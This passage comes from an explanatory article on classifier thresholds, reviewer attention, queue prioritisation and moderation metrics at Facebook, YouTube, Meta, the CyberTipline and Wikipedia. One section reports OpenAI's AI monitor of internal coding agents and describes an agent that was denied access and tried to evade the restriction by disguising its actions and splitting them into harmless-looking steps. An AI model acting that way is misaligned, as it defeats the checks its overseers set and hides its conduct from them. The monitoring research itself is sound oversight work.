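The effect gets worse with extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of rounds of Airport Scanner, a phone game about checking luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In a mixed queue, a reviewer who finds fraud every hour may still overlook the one conversation about a biological weapon, which is another reason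 to give catastrophic harms their own reviewers.

Nobody in these experiments read chat logs, so the miss rates may not carry over. If they did carry over, lowering the threshold would gain less than calculated, and the best threshold would change. At step 3, 1.5% of alerts are real. If reviewers missed 30% of those, they would catch about 60 incidents instead of 85, and the total loss would rise from $26,320 to $51,820 a day. Step 2 would then be better, as long as reviewers there missed less than about 17% of the incidents they read.

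*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to solve the problem, including a forced delay before people can answer and an eye tracker that shows them where they haven't looked. Planting known targets worked better. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Half of these contained a T for one group of students, and all of them did for the other. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any additional false alarms. Airports already add fake weapons to X-ray images, mainly to train and monitor their staff.

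At step 3, planting 534 conversations a day would raise the share of harmful ones to 10%. They would cost about $1,070 to review and would pay for themselves if reviewers found two more real incidents a day. But the planted conversations have to resemble the real harmful ones. In a further experiment by Becker and colleagues with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often they planted that kind, so planting fraud conversations probably won't help reviewers spot bomb plots.

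Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of common targets also increased false alarms in an earlier experiment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram. But a second reader for every alert would double the invented service's review costs, while the planted conversations would add only about 9%.

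### How security analysts see false alarms

Security operations centers, the teams that watch companies' networks for attacks, have worked with queues like this for years. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven centers. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. One lead analyst said that 99% of alarms were false and that the team still had to look at all of them.

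The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" to mean two things. Sometimes the tool is wrong and nothing relevant has happened. More often, according to one incident responder, the tool detects what it was built to detect, but there is an innocent explanation. Analysts call this a benign trigger. For example, a tool may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java at a company that knowingly keeps old systems running. One customer apparently sold folding tables, and every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database.

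The distinction matters because the two problems need different solutions. If a classifier flags a toxicologist's questions about lethal doses, a better classifier may flag them too, since they really are about lethal doses. Information about the account would help more. The company could note that the user works at a poison control center, but it would have to make sure that offenders can't easily get the same note.

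An earlier study found that analysts don't consider false positives a significant problem, which is hard to reconcile with complaints about a 99% false positive rate. The findings may differ because some analysts don't count benign triggers as false positives. A company that reports the precision of its alerts should therefore say how it counts benign triggers.

Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alarms as tedious work that can lead to burnout and eventually make people stop reacting. Their best-known example is the American retailer Target, whose new $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm in 2013 about the software hackers were using to steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted, possibly because staff there distrusted the tool. A single case can't show how often this happens. The researchers also interviewed only a small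 sample of people, recruited through managers, so the interviews are better evidence of how analysts think than of how many real attacks they overlook.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) is a small field study in which 12 employees of a security operations center judged real alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification.

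An accuracy of 83% is respectable when real and false alerts are about equally common. At step 1 of the invented service, reviewers who judged 83% of real alerts and 83% of false ones correctly would uphold 25 real alerts and five false ones. At step 3 they would uphold 71 real alerts and 948 false ones. Reviewers probably do much better than that on obviously harmless conversations, but the base rate affects their decisions just as it affects a classifier's. A company that suspends accounts after a single human review needs to know how often its reviewers wrongly uphold an alert.

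### Closing more cases

A manager with a backlog may set a target for how many cases each reviewer closes. Some security operations centers judge their analysts this way, and Alahmadi and colleagues found it hard to recruit participants partly because an hour-long interview meant closing fewer tickets.

If the invented service doubled each reviewer's target to 200 alerts a day, 29 reviewers could do the work of 57 at step 3, saving $5,600 a day. Each alert would get less than two and a half minutes. The saving would disappear if the faster pace made reviewers miss six more incidents a day, or 7% of those in the queue.

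Such a target also encourages reviewers to pick easy cases. Suppose some alerts flag short chats that take two minutes to review, and 1% of them are real incidents. Others flag long records of an AI agent's work that take eight minutes, and 5% of those are real. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can close 240 chats and find 2.4 incidents on average, or close 60 agent records and find three. A reviewer paid by the case will choose the chats, get credit for four times as much work and catch less harm. Ranking cases by expected harm per minute of review would be better. If each incident does $1,000 of harm, the expected harm per minute is $6.25 for the agent records and $5 for the chats.

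A reviewer can meet a target fastest by dismissing every alert, and ordinary quality checks may not detect this. At step 3, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98.5% of the time. If a supervisor rechecked 50 of these decisions, there would be a 47% chance that none involved a real incident, in which case the reviewer's record would look perfect. Planted cases would expose the problem much faster.

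The work can also be distressing, and high precision concentrates the worst material on fewer people. The single reviewer at step 1 reads 30 real incidents a day, which may include child abuse and detailed plans for violence. Each reviewer at step 3 reads one or two, along with almost 100 harmless conversations. A company that improves its classifier makes the job less boring, but it should probably use some of the saving to give the remaining reviewers shorter shifts, even though each would then review fewer cases.

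Throughput is still worth raising if the company does it by making cases easier to decide. If an alert includes the user's history and the reason for the flag, the reviewer doesn't have to look for them. If that cut the average review from 4.8 minutes to four, the team at step 3 could shrink from 57 to 48 without anyone reading less carefully. The analysts' complaints support this, since many were about alarms that came without an explanation or enough context to judge them.

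### Choosing what people read

A company can also treat its reviewers' time as fixed and ask how to use it best. Platforms typically do this with fixed thresholds. They remove posts that look clearly harmful, keep those that look clearly harmless and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng point out that this ignores how many cases are already waiting, and that a borderline post isn't always the one that most needs human review.

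A human reviewer adds little when posts of one type are slightly harmful on average and much alike, because the average is close to the harm of each post. Reviewers are more useful for a type that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible, because they can find the terrible posts.

Their method makes three decisions together. For each new post, the algorithm chooses whether to keep or remove it for now, whichever has the lower expected harm. It then sends the post to people if

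β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected harm per unit of time from the algorithm's own decision, and ℓ is how long people will keep viewing the post, so r × ℓ is roughly the harm a review could prevent. Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β sets how much the queue counts against that benefit. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm picks the type with the highest value of posts waiting multiplied by review speed.

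By the same reasoning, the invented service's threshold rises with its backlog. Suppose 3,682 alerts are waiting and 1.5% of them are real. The team decides one every 15 seconds, so reading a new conversation first delays all the others by 15 seconds. At $500 of harm per incident per day, that delay costs about $4.84. Adding the $2 review brings the total to $6.84, so the new conversation is worth reading first only if its chance of harm is at least about 0.7%, compared with 0.2% when the queue is empty.

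Lykouris and Weng tested their method in a simulation in which nine reviewers were available 80% of the time and two were available the rest of the time, enough to review at most 63% of the posts. The method's losses stayed close to those of an ideal benchmark. Methods that ignored the queue did much worse, even one that adjusted to the number of reviewers on duty. Their losses grew the longer posts stayed in circulation.

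A second simulation shows a danger in using every review for its immediate benefit. The algorithm learns only from posts that reviewers have read. One version used all its reviews on a type of post with a long lifetime and never sent reviewers any posts of another type, 95% of which were harmful, so it never learned to remove them. The solution was to send reviewers some posts purely so the algorithm could learn from them, with at most one such post waiting at any time.

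This work assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which the research on attention contradicts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that reviewers err and have different strengths. Suppose reviewer A is right about 95% of the time on violence cases and 90% on fraud cases, and reviewer B about 70% and 85%. A is better at both, but the day's queue has 50 cases of each type and each reviewer can take only 50 cases. They get about 90 right if A takes violence and B takes fraud, but only about 80 if they swap.

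Their system does this for a whole team. It learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be wrong about a particular case, then searches for the way to assign cases that gives the fewest expected errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is usually all a company has. It can also weight missed fraud more heavily than false alarms.

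The researchers tested the method on a public set of one million artificial bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts. The method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did better in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. In one scenario, where a missed fraud was about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost was 15% lower than with random assignment. Real analysts may be harder to predict than the simulated ones, whose errors followed a formula.

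Alves and colleagues also warn that the method could be unfair to good analysts. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate goes up, and a manager who compares error rates may wrongly conclude that the analyst is worse than the others. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases from time to time and judging people on those. This would also show whether an analyst's judgment has changed.

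### When AI does most of the reviewing

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how little review work may be left for people. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reads agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their end, including their reasoning and every tool they used. It looks for behavior that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules and rates the severity of each case, and people see only the suspicious ones.

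In five months, the system processed tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity in real use. Reading even 20 million sessions in that time would have taken more than 1,300 people, each reading 100 a day. A single reviewer could have handled the alerts, which averaged about seven a day, and spent an hour on each.

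With that much time, reviewers can look for causes. In one case, an agent was denied access and tried to get around the restriction by disguising its actions and splitting them into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent. One careful review can therefore prevent many later incidents. The cost table leaves out this benefit because it counts only the incident under review.

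OpenAI can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real use, so the low number of alerts doesn't show that the agents almost always behaved well. The monitor's precision is also unclear, because many of the alerts come from deliberate tests. Comparing the monitor with employees' own reports is only a partial check.

In the invented service, having an AI read the 5,660 alerts at step 3 costs $57 at one cent per review, compared with $11,320 for people. With that saving, the AI could miss up to 11 more incidents a day than people do without leaving the company worse off. If people catch all 85 incidents, the AI has to catch at least 74, or 87%. If people miss 30% because their attention drifts, the AI has to catch only 57% of the 85.

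But this leaves out wrongful decisions. If the AI reviewer upheld 1% of the false alarms and the company acted on its verdict, about 56 harmless users a day would lose their accounts. At $200 of harm per suspension, that would cancel almost the entire saving, so it is easier to trust an AI reviewer to dismiss alerts than to punish users.

So the company could let it dismiss alerts and have people confirm the rest. If it passed on 95% of the real incidents and 1% of the false alarms, people would get about 137 cases a day, 59% of them real. Two reviewers could handle these, instead of 57, and they would see real incidents often enough to stay alert. The total loss would be about $19,600 a day, compared with $26,320 for 57 reviewers who never missed anything.

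The workload of a team that small depends heavily on the AI reviewer's error rate. If the share of false alarms it passes on rose from 1% to 2%, perhaps after a model update, the two reviewers would get about 192 cases a day and be busy 96% of the time. At 3% they would get 248, and the backlog would grow by 48 cases a day.

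## Learning from content moderation on large platforms

Social media companies ran pipelines of classifiers and reviewers for years before chatbots became popular. Facebook and YouTube have changed what they tune these pipelines for, and have published figures that show some of the consequences.

### The proactive rate and the leaked estimates

Facebook used to report its progress against hate speech with a proactive rate, the share of removed posts that it had found before any user reported them. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) puts this rate at 23.6% for the last quarter of 2017. By 2021 it was above 97%, but that doesn't mean Facebook caught nearly all hate speech, because the rate leaves out posts that were never removed.

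Internal documents leaked in 2021 contained far lower estimates. In mid-2019, a senior engineer wrote that Facebook's automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech that broke its rules. He thought it would be very hard to exceed 10–20% soon without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team estimated 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes another document, whose author thought that Facebook deleted less than 5% of all hate speech posted and called even that optimistic.

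Both sets of figures can be true because they are fractions of different totals. Suppose people publish 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 4,000 of them, including 3,880 that it found itself. Its proactive rate is 3,880 / 4,000, or 97%. Its recall is 4,000 / 100,000, or 4%. The proactive rate leaves out the 96,000 posts that nobody removed.

The proactive rate can rise while the pipeline gets worse. Suppose Facebook originally removed 1,000 posts after user reports, in addition to the 3,880, for a proactive rate of about 80%. If it then neglected user reports and removed only 120 of those posts, the rate would rise to 97% and 880 more hateful posts would stay up. Something similar may have happened in 2019. According to the leaked documents, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which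 made its AI look more successful in the public statistics.

The proactive rate would be almost meaningless for a chatbot, because people who misuse one rarely report themselves. If the invented service received no user reports, its rate would be 100% whether it caught 90 harmful conversations a day or one.

Facebook disputed the conclusion that its technology was inadequate. Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, conceded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the proactive rate doesn't show what the company misses, but argued that counting removals is the wrong way to judge it. Rosen explained that the company removes a post automatically only when it is very confident, because many posts that look like hate speech come from people describing or condemning it. When it is less sure, it shows the post to fewer people. So Facebook had a separate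 threshold for each response, and the leaked estimates covered only the strictest one. A drawback of the milder response was that the accounts behind the posts went unpunished.

### Measuring what people see

Rosen wanted people to judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. For hate speech, prevalence was about 0.05% and had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. Prevalence differs from the base rate used so far because it counts a post once for every view and includes only the harm that remains after the pipeline has run.

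A prevalence of 0.05% is compatible with very low recall. If automatic removals prevented 5% of hateful views, prevalence without them would have been about 0.053%. This rough calculation suggests that automatic removal probably contributed little to the low prevalence. Prevalence seems to have been low mainly because hate speech was a small part of what people looked at, and perhaps because Facebook showed suspicious posts to fewer people.

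YouTube uses nearly the same measure, called the violative view rate. Reviewers judge a sample of what people watch, and YouTube uses their decisions to estimate the percentage of views that went to videos that break its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* calls it the primary metric for this work across the company. The NZ Herald reports that the rate was 0.16–0.18% in the last quarter of 2020, down from 0.63–0.72% three years earlier.

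YouTube argues that the speed of removal is a worse measure than views. One bad video may stay up for more than a day and get 100 views, while another gets thousands in the few hours before it is removed. A team with a target for removal time would prioritize the first kind, although the second reaches far more people.

The same announcement claims that automated flagging detects 94% of all rule-breaking content on YouTube. This is almost certainly another proactive rate, because YouTube's enforcement reports count automated flags as a share of removed videos. The NZ Herald then reported that computers detect 94% of problematic videos before anyone views them, which is also wrong. YouTube had said only that 75% were removed before reaching ten views.

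A small percentage can also represent a very large number. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against hate, estimated that daily Facebook users see more than half a trillion posts containing hate speech a year (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*). YouTube declined to publish the total number of views behind its percentage.

The percentage also depends on the rules. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that the violative view rate will rise when YouTube bans a new type of content. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight rise of this kind in early 2025, when YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling. The rise does not necessarily mean that viewers were seeing anything worse than before.

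View-based measures suit harms that come from being seen, such as insults or gore. They fit a chatbot less well, because its answer typically has one reader, who may have asked for it, and the victim is someone else. The closest equivalent is the share of conversations in which the model gave harmful help. If the invented service blocked all 90 conversations it flags before any harm was done, 10 in 1,000,000 would remain, or 0.001%. If harmless use then doubled, the rate would fall to 0.0005%, even though there would still be 10 harmful conversations a day. An AI company should therefore publish the estimated number of harmful conversations as well as the percentage.

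### Meta's change of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, announced that automatic filters would focus on illegal and severe violations. For milder ones, Meta would generally wait until someone reported a post. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that Meta would also require "much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta therefore moved from recall towards precision for mild harms, while still searching for severe ones.

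According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong, not counting action against large spam attacks. To reduce these errors, Meta switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes so that it could work on them, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

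The table follows mistakes and one type of content, violent and graphic posts on Facebook, whose prevalence changed more than most:

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 10–20% of actions in December | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Number in the US halved | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
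| Apr–Jun 2025 | Number in the US down by more than 75% since the effort began | Increased | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram, worldwide | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled them | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
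| Jan–Jun 2026 | About 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram at the end of June | 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter | Real-world events |

Halving the number of mistakes benefits the people whose posts stay up, but it doesn't mean that each removal became more accurate, because removals fell too. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals dropped by as much as 50%, including for hateful content and bullying. A company that goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 removals with 75 mistakes has halved its mistakes but is still wrong in 15% of its removals. SMEX argues that Meta's numbers look better partly because the company is looking for fewer violations.

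Precision probably improved somewhat. The December 2024 estimate implies that 80–90% of actions were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for enforcement precision, Meta's term for the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the figures at around 91% and 92% by mid-2026. The gain is small if precision started near 90%, but if it started near 80%, Meta has roughly halved its error rate.

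Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is far lower than one removal in ten because it divides the same mistakes by everything people posted rather than by the number of removals. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and a rate just below 0.1% would mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces.

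In early 2025, the share of removed content that Meta found before users reported it fell in a range of areas. Such a drop is expected when a company decides to wait for reports, although by the old proactive rate it would look like a decline in performance.

### What the change did to prevalence

Meta found that the prevalence of most types of violation stayed about the same in early 2025, although it was removing less. This may be because the posts it stopped removing had few viewers, or because it still limited how many people saw suspicious posts. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, after a spike in March. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused Meta of spinning the results as a victory.

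The clearest evidence of a downside is the increase in graphic violence in the second quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the increase directly to the changes made to reduce mistakes, and a company has little reason to blame its own policy wrongly. Meta then took further measures to limit the increase, such as improving its guidance for enforcement.

The rest is much harder to attribute. Graphic violence was about three times as prevalent in mid-2026 as at the end of 2024, but in between Meta had retrained its reviewers, which changed how they labeled the sample used to measure prevalence. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also attributes to labeling.

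Meta changed its rules at the same time as its thresholds. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta dropped certain restrictions on what people could write about immigration and gender. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so people could be seeing more of what Meta used to ban even if the measured prevalence of hateful conduct is stable.

Meta credits large language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. Precision held steady over that period, so the better tool may have reduced one kind of error without increasing the other. But Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, the violating posts they fail to remove may also go uncounted.

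Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports another success, an 80% drop in user reports of accounts impersonating prominent people. The drop is good news if users are encountering fewer impostors, but the leaked documents show that reports can also fall because a company changes how it handles them.

An AI company that plans to raise its thresholds could learn more from the change than Meta did. It could apply the new thresholds to a random half of its users for a month, keep the rules and the labeling constant, and compare the two halves. If the harms are very rare, a month might be too short to detect a difference in misses, but the difference in false alarms should be obvious.

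### Mistaken bans for child exploitation

While Meta was reporting fewer mistakes, tens of thousands of people complained that it had wrongly banned their accounts. Many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

One of them, a former teacher in London whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May 2025 and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. Instagram restored the account and apologized at the end of July, but banned him again within hours of the BBC asking Meta about him. He was afraid the police would come to his door. A 21-year-old woman in Texas, who wants to work in juvenile justice, lost her account for just over two weeks.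 She was never told which post was the problem, but suspects it was a photo of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops.

Meta admitted a problem with wrongly banned Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. The complaints don't show how common wrongful bans were, because people who deserved a ban may complain too, and many innocent people never contact a journalist. In July 2025, Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and images relating to children. If 1% of those removals were wrong, Meta falsely accused the owners of 6,350 accounts of a sexual offence involving children.

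The bans are consistent with Meta's figures on mistakes. Meta's new caution applied mainly to mild violations, and it kept searching for severe ones, including child exploitation. Enforcement precision also counts pieces of content, so wrongly deleting a joke could count the same as a wrong deletion that leads to someone losing their account.

On July 18, 2025, Meta widened its rule on child abuse content. It can now disable an account for liking or saving such content, where it previously mentioned only restricting some features (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). The change came too late to explain bans from April or May. It gives Meta more ways to catch offenders, but also to ban people who liked or saved a post by mistake.

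In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published its first case about a permanent ban. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who thought their own bans were wrong or didn't understand why they had been banned. Many said they were banned for child exploitation content although they had never posted anything like it. Others couldn't appeal, or believed no person had read their appeal.

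The Board upheld the ban in this case. The account, which had more than 70,000 followers, had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta didn't review either threat promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. So a company can miss obvious threats and ban harmless users at the same time.

The Board also criticized Meta for having no penalty between a mild one and a permanent ban. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts that break its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, and it had done this to the account in question ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Many users never broadcast live, so they would hardly notice this penalty. The Board suggested a read-only period instead, which would stop an offender from posting but harm an innocent user far less than losing the account.

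### Reports that the police can't use

American companies must report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center tries to locate the people involved and passes the reports to the police. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 1.7 million reports in the first quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* draws on interviews with 66 people from companies, the police and civil society. Many of them considered the system enormously valuable because it leads to the rescue of children and the arrest of abusers. But the study found that police were overwhelmed, and that the main difficulty was deciding which reports to investigate first. An officer may have two reports that each describe a person who uploaded a single image,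 and be unable to tell from them which will lead nowhere and which will uncover a child who is still being abused.

Suppose an officer receives 100 reports, five of which involve a child in danger, and has time to investigate 20. If the officer chooses at random, they will find one of the five on average. If better information in the reports let the officer rank all five in the top 20, they would find them all. The company's recall and precision would be the same in both cases.

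Companies could easily provide some of the missing information. The reporting form has a box for images that are probably memes, which people share out of outrage or as a bad joke. Companies have to report these images because they can still be illegal, but when a company doesn't tick the box, the police have to identify the memes themselves. Another box records whether an employee looked at the file. If the report doesn't show that someone did, the police may need a warrant to open the file, because of a 2021 court ruling. Human review at the company therefore saves work later, even when the automatic match was correct.

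The center can't simply tell companies what to look for. A court treated it as part of the government in 2016, so such instructions could turn a company's voluntary search into a warrantless government search, and courts might throw out the evidence. The researchers suggest that a different nonprofit publish the list of fields that matter most.

Platforms have the same incentive to over-report that banks have with suspicious transactions. Shelby Grossman, one of the Stanford researchers, told reporters that it "drives law enforcement nuts" to get reports about people who are clearly adults. She explained that companies report borderline images because they can be fined for not reporting an image they knew about if it turns out to be illegal (The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024)). The researchers write in Lawfare that officers believe they spend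 time on the wrong reports and overlook others that would have mattered.

In the trial of New Mexico's 2023 lawsuit against Meta, a witness testified that about two-thirds of the country's Internet Crimes Against Children units had at one point declined to accept Meta's tips because their quality had become so poor, MLex reports. She said there had been improvement over the last two years or so. State officials called many of the tips "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law.

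When a police unit refuses a company's tips, it loses the good ones along with the bad. At that point, lowering the threshold for a report reduces the number of children the police can help. AI companies that refer users to the police should therefore ask the police how many referrals they can investigate and what information they need.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automatic moderation. They must also publish how many users complained about decisions and how many decisions they reversed. The largest platforms must break down accuracy by EU language. Partly because of these requirements, Meta moved its voluntary reports to the same half-yearly schedule in 2026.

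The law doesn't fix one formula for the error rate, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and a platform removes 10,000 of them, 1,000 wrongly. Users appeal 300 removals and the platform restores 150 posts:

| What the platform calls its error rate | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful removals as a share of all posts | 1,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
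| Restored posts as a share of removals | 150 / 10,000 | 1.5% |
| Wrongful removals as a share of removals | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| Restored posts as a share of appeals | 150 / 300 | 50% |

The third figure is one minus precision, and it gives the most information of the four about the removals themselves. It also takes the most work to produce, because someone has to recheck a sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed. The second takes the least work, but it is also the figure that makes a platform look best if the platform makes appeals difficult.

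Appeals are an imperfect check. A human moderator confirmed the ban on Ryan's first appeal, so anyone measuring accuracy by appeals would have counted the ban as correct in June and as a mistake in July. Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed. People who pursue a case outside the platform probably have unusually strong ones, so this doesn't mean that half of all decisions are wrong.

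Even simple counts can be wrong. YouTube first reported that it had reinstated 31,183 videos in the third quarter of 2023, then found bugs in its reporting system and corrected the number to 26,483.

A breakdown by language is useful because moderation quality varies so much. The leaked Facebook documents describe anti-Muslim posts in India that the company mostly never flagged, because it had no classifiers for Hindi and Bengali. An error rate for automatic removals would not have exposed this gap, because a platform with no classifier for a language makes no automatic removals in it, and therefore no wrongful ones. To find the problem, the platform would have to measure recall, the share of violating posts it catches, in each language.

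### Wikipedia's public thresholds

Volunteers on Wikipedia have to deal with vandalism, such as insults or invented facts added to articles. Since 2010, a program called ClueBot NG has helped them by undoing some of these edits on the English edition within seconds. Its volunteer developers publish how they choose the threshold for undoing an edit. They set the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly undo, and accept whatever share of vandalism it catches at that setting.

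They estimate that the bot catches about 55% of vandalism when it is allowed to undo up to 0.25% of good edits. They considered that too many mistakes and lowered the limit to 0.1%, at which the bot catches about 40%. This limit is the false-alarm budget described earlier, set here by people who have to answer to those affected.

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. At the stricter setting, the bot would undo 2,000 of them along with 95 good edits, so 95% of its actions would be right. At the looser setting, it would undo 2,750 along with about 238 good ones. By choosing the stricter setting, the developers leave 750 more acts of vandalism in place to avoid 143 mistakes, as if wrongly undoing a good edit were at least five times as bad as leaving vandalism for a person to find. That seems reasonable, because other volunteers also look for vandalism, while a newcomer whose first contribution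 disappears within seconds may never come back.

An AI company can copy the method but not the number, because harm on the invented service is 500 times rarer than vandalism in this example. With the same error rates, only about 4% of the actions taken on the service would be right.

In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers, launched ORES, a service that estimated how likely each edit was to be damaging. Developers who built tools on ORES could choose a goal and ask for the threshold that met it. The developer of a bot that undoes edits automatically could require a precision of at least 90% and get the threshold with the highest recall at that level. Volunteers who check edits by hand could instead set a minimum recall and ask for the threshold that left them the fewest edits to read.

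Aaron Halfaker and Stuart Geiger, who described the system in 2020, give an example of the second kind. ORES returned a threshold of 0.299 for a recall of at least 75% on the English Wikipedia. Only 21.5% of the edits above it were damaging, but volunteers could skip 88% of all edits. Out of 100,000 edits, they would read 12,000 and find about 2,600 damaging ones. They would miss about 860 others among the 88,000 they skipped.

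Wikipedia's page of recent changes offered several of these thresholds. A volunteer with little time could look only at edits that were very likely to be damaging, and someone more thorough could include those that might be. Each language community could also have its own settings. The foundation has since replaced ORES with newer models, but a later tool, Automoderator, still lets each community set the threshold for undoing edits automatically.

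This openness is easier for Wikipedia than for an AI company. Every Wikipedia edit is public, so anyone can check what a bot missed, and a volunteer can reverse a wrong decision with one click. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and publishing the exact threshold might help offenders stay below it. A company could still publish its limit on false alarms and the recall it estimates at that limit, since an offender can't learn from either figure how to word a request.

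## Measuring what the pipeline misses

A company that reviews its alerts can calculate its precision from the results. At the third of its four thresholds, the hypothetical service raises 5,660 alerts a day and reviewers uphold 85, so precision is 1.5%. Recall is harder to measure because it is 85 divided by all the incidents that day, and nobody has read the other 994,340 conversations to count the incidents in them.

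The review software produces figures for precision, review speed and cost per alert every day. Estimating recall requires a separate project, and the estimate has a wide margin of error. Managers therefore tend to set targets for the numbers they already have, as Facebook did with its proactive rate.

People who see only what a search has found can badly overestimate what share of the relevant material it found. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search program on almost 40,000 documents from a large corporate lawsuit. Two defense lawyers wrote requests, and paralegals kept refining each search until the requesting lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Across the 40 requests that the researchers measured, the searches had found an average of 20%.

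Precision was 79%, so the lawyers mostly received useful documents and had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong. Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers had mistaken precision for recall. Precision was somewhat higher for the searches the lawyers accepted at once, but the difference was not statistically significant.

To find what the searches had missed, the researchers sampled parts of the collection that seemed likely to hold relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents weren't ordinary search results. This method didn't count any relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so the true recall may have been lower than 20%.

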